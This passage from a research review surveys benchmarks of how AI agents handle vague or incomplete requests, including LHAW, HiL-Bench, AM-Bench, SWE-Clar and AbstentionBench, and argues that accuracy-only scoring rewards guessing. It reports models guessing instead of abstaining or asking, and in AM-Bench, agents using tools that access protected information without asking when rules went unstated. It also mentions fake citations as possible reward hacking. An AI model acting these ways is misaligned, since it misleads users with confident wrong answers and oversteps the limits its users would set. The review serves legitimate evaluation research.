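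Unlike in real work, the agents also could not ask questions, and nobody corrected them. The ban on questions may have changed little, since Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asks for clarification in only about 3% of turns. But developers in SWE-chat corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of turns. Someone who sends a short first message may expect to add the rest after seeing a first attempt, but RealSWE grades only that attempt.

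The person asking may also not know everything the task requires. For *BASIS* (2026), software engineers reviewed longer SWE-chat sessions and found 47 in which following the instructions literally was not enough to meet the project's needs. In RealSWE, by contrast, someone had written a full description before the researchers cut it down.

### Benchmarks built from real requests

*Saving SWE-Bench* (Garg, Steenhoek and Huang) rewrote existing coding tasks in the style of real requests before RealSWE did. Kim and colleagues point out that it changed several properties of each description at once, which makes it hard to tell which change lowered a score.

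Other benchmarks use real requests instead of imitating them. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, draws the tasks in its CursorBench from sessions with its product. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes two of them. In one, the user gives a stack trace (the list of function calls that led to a crash) and the single word "fix". In the other, the user blames the wrong part of the program, and the model has to decide whether to challenge that diagnosis.

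At the start of December 2026, the top score on CursorBench 4.1 was 65.4%, from Gemini 4 Neon at its highest effort setting. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 58.1%, while the older Opus 5 had solved nearly all of the repaired SWE-Bench Pro. Vague requests probably explain some of the difference between the two benchmarks, but the tasks differ too. CursorBench includes long projects, and Epoch AI lists planning and code review among the benchmark's task types. Without a fully specified version of the same tasks, nobody can tell how much vagueness lowers the scores.

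More effort raises scores on these tasks but also costs more. Gemini 4 Neon scored 45.5% at its lowest effort setting, with 26 steps and $1.26 per task. Its top score took 73 steps and $10.67 per task. Some of the extra work may have gone into finding out what the user meant, and some into doing the job more carefully.

Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* presents a benchmark whose task descriptions are a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro. Each task comes with the project's rules on testing and style, but the agent has to infer the rest of what the maintainer wants.

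Even a benchmark built from real requests can filter out vagueness, as Meta's internal benchmark, Harvest, shows. In *REAP*, Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026) gave agents the exact words that Meta's developers had typed, and five leading models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of the tasks. To match each request to one finished change, they excluded any change that had taken more than one conversation and used only conversations with a single prompt. This makes the grading more reliable, but it leaves out requests that developers had to come back and clarify.

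## Agents that must notice a missing detail and ask for it

The agents in RealSWE and the SWE-bench tests had nobody to ask. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took tasks that agents could already do, removed details from the instructions, and gave the agents a tool for questioning a simulated user, a language model that plays the person who made the request. Like SWE-Bench Pro, LHAW comes from Scale AI.

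### How LHAW removes a detail

The tasks come from the benchmarks SWE-Bench Pro, MCP-Atlas, and TheAgentCompany. In MCP-Atlas, an agent has to choose and use tools from many services. TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software company.

First, a language model reads the complete instructions and marks the pieces of information that it could remove. It sorts them into four dimensions:

- Goal: what the agent should produce, such as a report with certain columns.
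- Constraint: rules and limits, such as a budget or a date range.
- Input: where the data is, such as a file name.
- Context: background knowledge, such as which people "the team" refers to.

The model also gives each piece a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality (how badly a wrong value would damage the result) and for guessability (how easily the agent could work out the right value). These set the priority for removal:

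priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

A required name for the output file has a priority of 1, because nothing else in the task reveals it. The name of an equally critical input file has a priority of 0.5, because the agent might find it by listing the folder's contents.

Next, the model rewrites the instructions without one or more of these pieces. It can delete a piece, replace it with vague words or replace it with a generic phrase. One task asks the agent to format a spreadsheet:

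| Version | Instruction about color | Instruction about alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "Change the background color of top-header cells to skyblue (#87CEEB)" | "Make sure all cell values are horizontally centered in their cells" |
| Deleted | "Change the background color of top-header cells" | "Make sure all cell values are in their cells" |
| Vague | "to a specific shade of blue" | "centered in their cells" |
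| Generic | "to an appropriate color" | "suitably aligned in their cells" |

A careful agent might notice that an instruction in the deleted version makes no sense, but the vague version reads like something a colleague would write.

Finally, agents attempt each new version three times. Pu and colleagues call a version outcome-critical if every attempt fails, divergent if some attempts succeed but the end results differ, and benign if every attempt reaches the same successful result. If all the attempts fail in the same way, a language model checks whether the edit has created a different but complete task, and Pu and colleagues discard the version if it has. For example, removing the age range from a request for all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a valid request for all users.

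Of the 233 candidates from TheAgentCompany, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent, 15 were benign, and 18 were new tasks. The final benchmark has 285 versions from the three sources, all made by deletion.

### What asking recovered

With the original instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every MCP-Atlas task in at least one of three attempts. It solved 60.5% with one piece of information missing and 38.7% with two missing. A tool for asking the user questions raised those scores to 73.7% and 80.6%, respectively.

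Pu and colleagues suggest that asking helped more when two pieces were missing because the user had more to tell. A larger gap may also be easier to notice. But the two groups contain only 38 and 62 tasks, so chance may explain why the final score was higher with two pieces missing than with one.

Most of the recovery came from outcome-critical versions, where Opus 4.5 rose from 14% to 70%. On divergent versions it rose only from 73% to 77%. The table gives the results for all 100 MCP-Atlas versions.

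| Model | Attempts with a question | Score without asking | Score with asking | Points gained per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% | 15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% | 72% | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% | 17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% | 15 |

GPT-5.2 tended to ask for information it already had or could have found, while the Gemini models tended to leave out questions they needed to ask. GPT-5.2 gained about half as much per question as the other models.

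However, a model that asks too rarely can still score well on gain per question. On TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question, at 24 points per 100 questions, but it asked in only 18% of attempts and gained just 4.8 points in total. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and rose from 69% to 91%, while Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and stayed at 79%.

The agent's instructions also affect how often it asks. Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 attempts when its instructions described the user as waiting in a live session. When they described the user as a busy executive, it asked 124 and recovered less of the lost performance. Changing a sentence in the prompt can therefore reduce under-asking.

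### How the choice of tasks shaped the scores

Opus 4.5 had a perfect score on the original tasks because Pu and colleagues kept an MCP-Atlas task only if Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had each solved it at least once. Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which were not used to select tasks, scored 87% and 93% on the original tasks.

Pu and colleagues also chose the mix of edited versions. Half of the MCP-Atlas versions are outcome-critical, which means they were included because agents had already failed them. A different mix would have produced a different drop, so the fall from 100% to 47% does not show how often vague requests fail in ordinary use. The comparison between asking and not asking is better evidence because it uses the same versions in both conditions.

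A request's label can also vary with the agent. Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the outcome-critical SWE-Bench Pro versions without asking anything, so three failed attempts by one agent don't prove that another agent needs the missing detail.

The scoring is lenient too. An agent that picks at random among three equally likely readings of a request has a 70% chance of picking the right one at least once in three attempts, and pass@3 requires only one success. On MCP-Atlas, an attempt passes if it meets 75% of the task's checkpoints.

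The agents had unusually good conditions for asking, because the simulated user had the original instructions and the exact details that Pu and colleagues removed. It answered only questions about those details. Real users may not know the missing details or may get them wrong. Agents with the question tool also received a warning that the task "may be missing critical information", so some of the gain may come from the warning rather than the answers.

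A pass rate also does not show how an agent failed. The agent may not have noticed that a detail was missing, may have noticed and guessed, or may have asked a question that did not elicit the detail.

### Gaps the agent never notices

Many gaps in a task only become visible once the work has begun. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) has 300 coding and database tasks, each with three to five gaps that people wrote into it. In one, the agent has to count "quick pit stops" in racing data, but nothing defines "quick". Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written task.

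With complete information, Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks and 69.1% of the coding tasks in at least one of three attempts. When details were missing and it had a tool to ask for them, it solved 39.3% of the database tasks and 9.4% of the coding tasks. GPT-5.4 asked about only 23% of the missing details in the database tasks, and its score fell from 86.0% to 17.3%.

Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking. An agent must resolve every gap to pass, so the chance of failure grows with each gap. An agent that independently catches each of four gaps 61% of the time will catch all four in about 14% of attempts. It has a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts, which is close to Opus 4.6's score on the database tasks.

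An agent may notice a missing detail and still not ask about it. But Trinh and colleagues also analyzed more than 3,600 failed attempts, and in one of the three main patterns, the agent was confident in a wrong belief and showed no sign of having noticed a gap.

In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) studied unintentional gaps in 163 real requests from 31 Python and Java projects, keeping the original wording. They used the developers' discussions, code and tests to identify the requirements each request left unstated, an average of 4.5 per task. For example, the data-cleaning program OpenRefine stripped spaces from tab-separated files even when the user had turned that setting off. The fix had to leave comma-separated files unchanged, but the request did not mention them.

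Zhou and colleagues tested three coding agents with six models each. The best pairing, OpenCode with Kimi K3, solved 49.7% of the tasks, and the average was 31.5%. A language model then attributed each failed attempt to a stage of the work. Missed requirements were the largest category for most pairings and accounted for between 24.5% and 46.0% of all attempts.

That share may be too high, for two reasons. The judge blamed the earliest stage at which the agent went wrong, and understanding the requirements comes first. Some of the "requirements" may also be just one developer's choices, since Zhou and colleagues derived them partly from that developer's change. The agents had no user to ask, so SWE-RPG measures how well they infer missing details but not whether they would ask for them.

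### Gaps the agent fills with a guess

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested three deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations, on research questions with the scope, technical terms or preferences removed. They chose these details because three junior researchers had added them most often when rephrasing their own queries. The agents often failed to recognize that something was missing, and when they did recognize it, they often went ahead without asking.

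The reports met the original request less well, but their citations still supported their claims about as often as before. Checking the citations may therefore not reveal that a report covers the wrong period or population.

Vague wording may encourage this kind of guessing. In a side test on TheAgentCompany, Pu and colleagues edited the same details in three ways. Gemini 3 Flash solved 29.6% of the tasks when the details were removed, 27.5% when they were replaced with generic phrases and 19.2% when they were replaced with vague words. Pu and colleagues suggest that a phrase such as "the file" leads the agent to confidently assume the wrong thing, while it notices more easily when a detail is missing entirely.

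Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *AM-Bench*. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks, one complete and six in which the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in each of four harnesses, three times per version, for 20,160 attempts. An attempt succeeded only if the agent finished the task and followed the rules in the complete version.

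| Instructions | Finished the task | Followed the rules | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information in all three areas. AM-Bench is stronger evidence than Pu and colleagues' comparison, which covers only one model on versions of 13 tasks. Vague wording can mislead an agent more than missing information does, but it generally doesn't.

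In the last row of the table, where the constraints were missing, agents finished as many tasks as they did with complete instructions, but no attempt succeeded. This result needs careful reading because the agents were never told the rules they broke. The tasks include tools that give access to protected information, and this version of the request doesn't forbid using them. A cautious agent might have asked before using one, but few did. A user who forgot to mention a rule would see a finished task and might never learn that the agent had broken it.

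### Model and harness pairings

DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest average on the six incomplete versions in AM-Bench, at 24.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna were the top two of the five models when instructions were complete, but came fourth and fifth when they were incomplete. The ranking changed much more than in RealSWE, which is evidence against relying on rankings from complete instructions when requests are vague.

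The harness also affected the results. Switching from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average success by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1 points. Agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of attempts in NullClaw, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses.

Nobody answered those questions, so an agent that stopped to wait for a reply usually failed. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced each attempt that contained a question with the same pairing's average result on the complete instructions. The success rate on tasks with a missing goal rose from 12.5% to 36.6%, but on tasks with missing constraints it rose only from 0% to 3.2%. NullClaw went from 2.3 points behind the Codex harness to 6.4 points ahead. The models' ranking did not change, so the penalty for asking does not explain why the GPT models fell.

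AM-Bench also shows how much pass@3 can overstate an agent's reliability. On the incomplete versions, DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded in at least one of three attempts 39.9% of the time, but in all three only 11.0% of the time.

### Questions that miss the detail

An agent can ask a question and still not learn what it needs. Pu and colleagues had a language model review every attempt in which an agent asked something. The most common fault was bundling several questions into one, but this was almost as common across all these attempts as in the failed ones, so it probably caused few failures. Asking about the wrong thing was more closely linked to failure. The model flagged this fault in 41% of all these attempts and 58% of the failed ones. It flagged asking too few questions in 26% of all these attempts and 48% of the failed ones.

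*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents also stop asking too early. Its 100 tasks are built from software jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork, each of which paid at least $4,000. The agent starts with an incomplete request and some project files. It can ask a simulated client any number of questions, and a second model checks the client's replies. The agent must then build the software without further contact.

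GPT-6 Astra, the best of nine models, passed all the tests on 67% of the tasks. For two weaker models, Li and colleagues also measured the results without a client and with complete requirements.

| Model | No client | After asking the client | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking helped a lot, but both models would have scored at least 26 points higher still with the complete requirements. Agents ended the conversation after the client had fully explained, on average, only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model, even though they could ask unlimited questions and had been told to clarify the important details. Misunderstanding was a smaller problem. When Li and colleagues tested agents on requirements that the client had fully explained, 3% to 6% of their answers were wrong and 2% to 15%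 were incomplete.

More opportunities to ask did not help. When Li and colleagues also let agents ask questions during coding, GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell from 49% to 26% and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. The researchers suggest that the agents confused their old assumptions with the client's new answers. These results are compatible with HiL-Bench, where agents found most gaps only after they had started to explore, because SWE-Clar lets agents inspect the project files before they ask. Together, the results favor having agents explore first, then ask, then build.

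### Training agents to ask better questions

Vijayvargiya and colleagues, whose *Asking What Matters* measured the effect of cutting details from bug reports, also trained Clariti, a small model with 8 billion parameters, to ask for those details. Clariti reads an incomplete report and writes questions. A simulated user answers them from the full report, and a separate coding agent then attempts the repair.

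Training rewarded four qualities. A question should not ask for something the report already contains, it should be specific to the bug, the user should be able to answer it, and it should concern information that tends to affect success. The results on 250 incomplete reports were:

| Who asked the questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
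| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Clariti | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

Clariti recovered three-quarters of the loss. It solved only three more tasks than GPT-5, so the two are about equal in success, but Clariti asked far fewer questions. In one bug report, the documentation program Sphinx had added unwanted spaces to a PDF. Clariti asked for a screenshot, an example that reproduces the problem and the software versions. GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether the spaces came from the text or from the typesetting program's internal spacing, which the person reporting the bug was unlikely to know.

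The reward for answerable questions mattered most. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues left it out, the success rate fell to 24.4%, barely above the rate without any questions. Even with this reward, only about 37% of the final model's questions had an answer in the full report. Clariti struggles most with gaps that an agent can recognize only by understanding the code in depth, and GPT-5 handles those better.

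Training can also improve an agent's decision about whether to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) presents a training method tested on IN3, a mix of vague and complete instructions. The trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions and made the right choice on 84% of all instructions. Other methods asked about vague instructions at similar rates but made the right choice much less often overall. An agent that asks about everything would never miss a vague instruction, so a test also needs complete instructions to reveal over-asking.

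### Details the user does not have

LHAW, HiL-Bench and SWE-Clar assume that the user knows the missing detail. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents 64 software and research tasks in which the user does not know it, but the agent could find it in the project. In one, an online checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. The payment records show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through and only the confirmation was lost. An agent that follows the instruction literally will charge customers twice. Asking the user would not help, because the user has not seen the pattern.

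Eight leading models scored 53 to 67 percentage points lower on their first submission when they received only the user's partial instruction. The best of them, MiMo-v2.6-Pro, fell from 81.3% to 28.1%. Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts, including some by weaker models, and found that the agent mishandled the available evidence in 72. In 21 of the 100, the agent ran a check whose output showed the problem and then failed to fix it.

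Both kinds of gap are common in practice. Liu and colleagues also studied 100 real sessions from SWE-chat and found that 56% of the first instructions left out something the project turned out to need. Developers added useful requirements later, and an agent could have inferred 52% of these from the project. For most of the others, it would have had to ask.

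## Questions that cannot be answered as asked

The simplest way to test whether a model notices missing information is to ask it a single question that lacks a fact needed to answer it or rests on a false premise. The model has no files to search and no long task to finish. To pass, it has to abstain, which means declining to answer or saying that nobody can answer the question as asked. Most tests also accept a request for the missing fact.

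### One problem with and without a fact

If James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, his weekly total is 3 × 3 × 60 = 540 meters. Without the length of a sprint, we can work out only that he runs nine sprints a week, or 9d meters if each is d meters long. A model's reply can be this partial answer, a request for the length, or a number based on a made-up length.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, define a missing premise as a fact whose removal leaves a question that had one valid answer with none or several. They removed one number from each of 582 problems in GSM8K, the grade-school math benchmark, and one premise from each of 58 competition problems. They also wrote 50 formulas with undefined variables and made 300 mismatched problems, such as a story about cookies that ends with a question about pencils.

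The table shows results on the GSM8K problems for two ordinary models and three reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Length is in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

| Model | Type | Abstained when a fact was missing | Length with all facts | Length with a fact missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 46.9% | 212 | 202 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Ordinary | 44.0% | 246 | 219 |
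| o1 | Reasoning | 55.7% | 348 | 838 |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | 23.7% | 384 | 1,516 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Reasoning | 16.5% | 1,226 | 3,246 |

The reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when the problem had no answer. They often noticed early that information was missing, but then reread the question and guessed at what the user meant. The extra text rarely helped, although o1 abstained more often than any other model in the table. None of the five abstained on more than 1.4% of the complete problems, so they could have been much more cautious.

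### What reasoning training did

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. The questions lack context, have an unclear intent, contain a false premise, call for an opinion, have no known answer, or have an answer that may have changed since the model was trained. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't given. A response counts as an abstention if it avoids a definite answer, so a partial answer or a clear caveat can count.

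Models were good at abstaining on questions that nobody can answer, with near-perfect scores on one such dataset, but they almost never abstained on a set of medical questions with missing details. Llama models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters did about as well overall as one with 8 billion.

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they abstained less even in math and science, where their training had made them more accurate. Fan and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-32B abstained on 44% of the incomplete GSM8K problems, while s1.1, a version of it trained to reason, abstained on 16%.

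When Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 tokens to 4,096, it solved more problems but abstained no more often, and on one dataset it abstained less often. The model's reasoning often included doubts that its final answer left out. Both kinds of model did better when a system prompt (standing instructions given before the user's question) described when to abstain.

Some of these failures are more surprising because a person would notice the missing information at once. For the altered math and science problems, the researchers deleted everything before the question itself, so the sprint problem would become "How many total meters does he run a week?", with no mention of James or sprints.

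### Choosing the right question

A model that notices a gap still has to know what to ask. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests this with problems that lack exactly one necessary fact. Suppose Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the problem asks how many are left. The only useful question is how many she started with, since the problem already says how many she ate. The model chooses from a list of questions, which makes grading objective.

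The best models of the time chose the right question for more than 80% of the math problems, but for only 40% to 50% of the logic puzzles and the planning problems, which involve stacking blocks. Part of this difference comes from the number of choices. A math problem offers 3.5 on average, a logic puzzle 38 and a planning problem 46, so a random guess is much more likely to be right in math. But models also chose the wrong question for problems they could solve when no information was missing. In the planning problems, they tended not to choose "not sure" even when it was on the list.

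### Newer models

The models in those three studies are now obsolete. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested newer open models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters on questions from QuestBench and AbstentionBench. The reasoning models still abstained less reliably than they answered, and the gap was larger than in their non-reasoning counterparts. This happened even though the researchers told the models in the prompt to abstain if information was missing.

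The researchers also gave a small set of the questions to people and analyzed 83 participants' answers. People recognized unanswerable questions at a rate well above chance, and every reasoning model did worse. The comparison somewhat favors the people, because they had to choose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable" before doing anything else, whereas the models had to point out the problem unprompted.

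Training can reduce this weakness. The models identified what was missing within about the first quarter of their reasoning, so Tsvilodub and colleagues penalized reasoning beyond that point. In several small models, this improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%, and the models kept their ability to answer complete questions.

Larger models can reliably reject a false premise when the prompt gives them an option for doing so. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models had to classify 200 invented species of microbe and could answer "NA" for unknown species. GPT-5 rejected 97.5% of the invented names and Grok 4 rejected 96%. The worst model, a Llama with 3 billion parameters, rejected 8%.

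Without such a prompt, a more capable model may still guess. According to the blog Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 set a record of 57% accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, in April 2026. On the questions it did not get right, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer nearly nine times in ten, which would make more than a third of all its answers wrong. The leading models of late 2026 are newer than any of these and may do better.

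### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that benchmarks encourage this behavior. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing scores higher even if p is 1%. Developers choose models and training methods partly by their benchmark scores, so they favor models that guess.

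Researchers examined ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In SWE-bench, an agent that says it cannot tell what the user wants scores the same as one that submits a broken patch. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its grading instructions could still rank "I don't know" below an otherwise fair answer that contains invented facts.

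The same four researchers expanded the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026), which includes results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. Some of the percentages below were calculated from the published scores by subtraction.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 43 |
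| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 7 |
| o4-mini | 21% | 77% | 3% | −56 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16% | 21% | 63% | −5 |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.5 has the lowest accuracy of the four larger models, but it moves ahead of GPT-5 and Grok 4 when each wrong answer subtracts a point. The researchers used default settings and did not equalize costs, so the table is better evidence of how scoring rules affect rankings than of which model is best.

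### A stated price for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose to penalize wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The instructions set a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 preprint misprints this as 2), so answering pays only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

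| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 0 |

Exams have long used such penalties. Examples include India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Stating the rule matters because the right amount of caution depends on the use. A wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, while a wrong guess about an elevator's weight limit could kill someone. A model given the penalty can adjust its caution, and the same model could do best at every threshold.

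Stating a one-point penalty for wrong answers raised the scores of all four larger models on SimpleQA. GPT-5 went from 0.05 points per question to 0.18. Kalai and colleagues then added a check: the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. On the usual test, this cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With the stated penalty, the check raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55, and the other three models' scores also rose.

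However, the models did not adjust enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than they would have done by answering "I don't know" to every question.

Few benchmarks have adopted this scoring. The nearest example in the Nature article is the "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, making guessing worthwhile only above 50% confidence. Kalai and colleagues suggested adding this rule to the prompt, so Anthropic had adopted the penalty without stating the threshold. Training a model to follow different thresholds is harder than stating them. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a method for this and notes that an earlier one failed to make models behave differently at different thresholds.

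A benchmark that rewards abstention also has to reward correct answers. One common measure, the hallucination rate, counts wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct. The data-labeling company Kili Technology points out in *Kimi K3's Benchmarks and Hallucinations* that Cohere's Command A+ had a low hallucination rate of 14% but answered only 9% of questions correctly.

### Objections to the incentive account

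A model might guess because its training rewarded guessing, or because it cannot detect that it lacks the answer. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but do not separate them experimentally.

Other work partly supports the incentive account. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but do not indicate this in their answers. Kirichenko and colleagues also tracked the Tülu family of models through training and found that abstention fell after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. But on questions with missing context, it had already fallen sharply in an earlier stage, when the models learned by imitating example answers. The two reasoning models behind the 24% drop had also learned to reason by imitation, so right-or-wrong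 grading could have affected them only indirectly, through the models they imitated. Another plausible cause is a shortage of training examples with missing information.

Even with better incentives, a developer who wants far fewer errors has to accept fewer right answers as well. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes confidence that is accurate on average from confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated. But if it answered only when at least 75% confident, it would answer nothing, losing 70 right answers for every 30 wrong ones it avoided. On a scale that measures this separation, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, real models mostly score between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions.

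Kalai and colleagues state that their theory judges an answer by the question alone, which is its most important limit for vague requests. If someone asks about phones and means landlines, a good answer about cellphones is wrong only because of what the person had in mind, and the theory does not cover such cases. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold. The scoring rule could still apply to a vague request if the grader knew the intended meaning, but "I don't know" would be a poor response when the user could clarify the request in a sentence.

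### From planted gaps to ordinary requests

In QuestBench and the missing-premise problems, researchers deliberately leave out a fact and keep the question only if nobody can answer it without that fact. The questions used for comparison are complete, so a model could get a perfect score by flagging every omission. Doing so in ordinary work would be a nuisance, because agents can often succeed without the missing details, as they did in RealSWE.

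These tests also don't distinguish between the reasons a model can't answer a question. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) separates flawed questions from questions that a particular model cannot answer. The two call for different responses. If a user leaves out the dog's weight, the model should ask for it. If the model doesn't know a historical date, asking the user won't help, but searching might.

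Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested how far the skill of recognizing unanswerable questions carries over from one set of questions to another. In six open models, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. A probe trained on one set of math problems with missing facts also worked on another, scoring 0.77 to 0.97 on the same scale from chance to perfect. Probes also carried over between two sets of questions about passages that lacked the answer. How well they carried over between math and passages varied widely, depending on the model and the part of it that the probe read.

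The probes failed on conversations where a user revealed the necessary facts one message at a time. In four models, a probe trained on single questions indicated that the user had given enough information one or two messages too early in 74% to 98% of conversations. Probes trained on conversations did much better, but no better than a program based only on which words the user had typed.

Kamiński and colleagues then used the conversation probes to decide when a model should ask a question, which a simulated user answered. The probes identified the right moments far more often than chance, but the models did not reliably complete more tasks than when they responded as usual. Perfect timing would have added at most 8 percentage points to the success rate achieved with the probes. Most of the remaining failures came after the user had answered, because the models made poor use of the new information.

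## Requirements that emerge in conversation, with simulated and real users

People often explain what they want over several messages. Someone asks for a 35-minute playlist, then names two artists, then says how long each should play. By the end the model has all the requirements, but it has to combine them and drop any assumption that proved wrong. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measures the difference this makes by giving models the same tasks in one message and in several.

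### One problem in five messages

One task is a GSM8K problem in which Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the solver must work out how long he needs to reach 60. Eight melt every hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

Laban and colleagues split this problem into five pieces. The first contains only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready. The others add that the fight is with his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that receives the melting rate last may already have answered "three hours", which was reasonable at the time, and now has to replace that answer.

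The researchers split instructions for six kinds of task: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving math problems, describing a table in a sentence, and summarizing documents with citations. A language model proposed the splits, and the researchers reviewed every one. They prepared 90 to 120 instructions for each kind.

In each conversation, GPT-4o-mini plays the user and has all the pieces. It opens with the overall goal and then reveals at most one piece per message, choosing whichever fits best, such as one that answers a question the model has asked. Another component checks whether each of the model's replies contains an answer and grades any answer it finds. The conversation ends when an answer is right or the pieces run out. Nobody tells the model at the start that more information is coming.

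Each model received every task in three forms: the original instruction, the instruction split into pieces and listed in one message, and the same pieces given one at a time. The list is a check on the splitting, because scores would fall with the list too if splitting had lost information or made the instruction confusing.

### Lower scores and less consistency

For the final version of the paper, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models ten times on each instruction in each form, for more than 200,000 conversations. The list kept 95.1% of the original performance on average. Giving the pieces one at a time lowered performance by 39%, and every model did worse on every kind of task. The results for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models they tested, were:

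| Task | Original instruction | Pieces in one list | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
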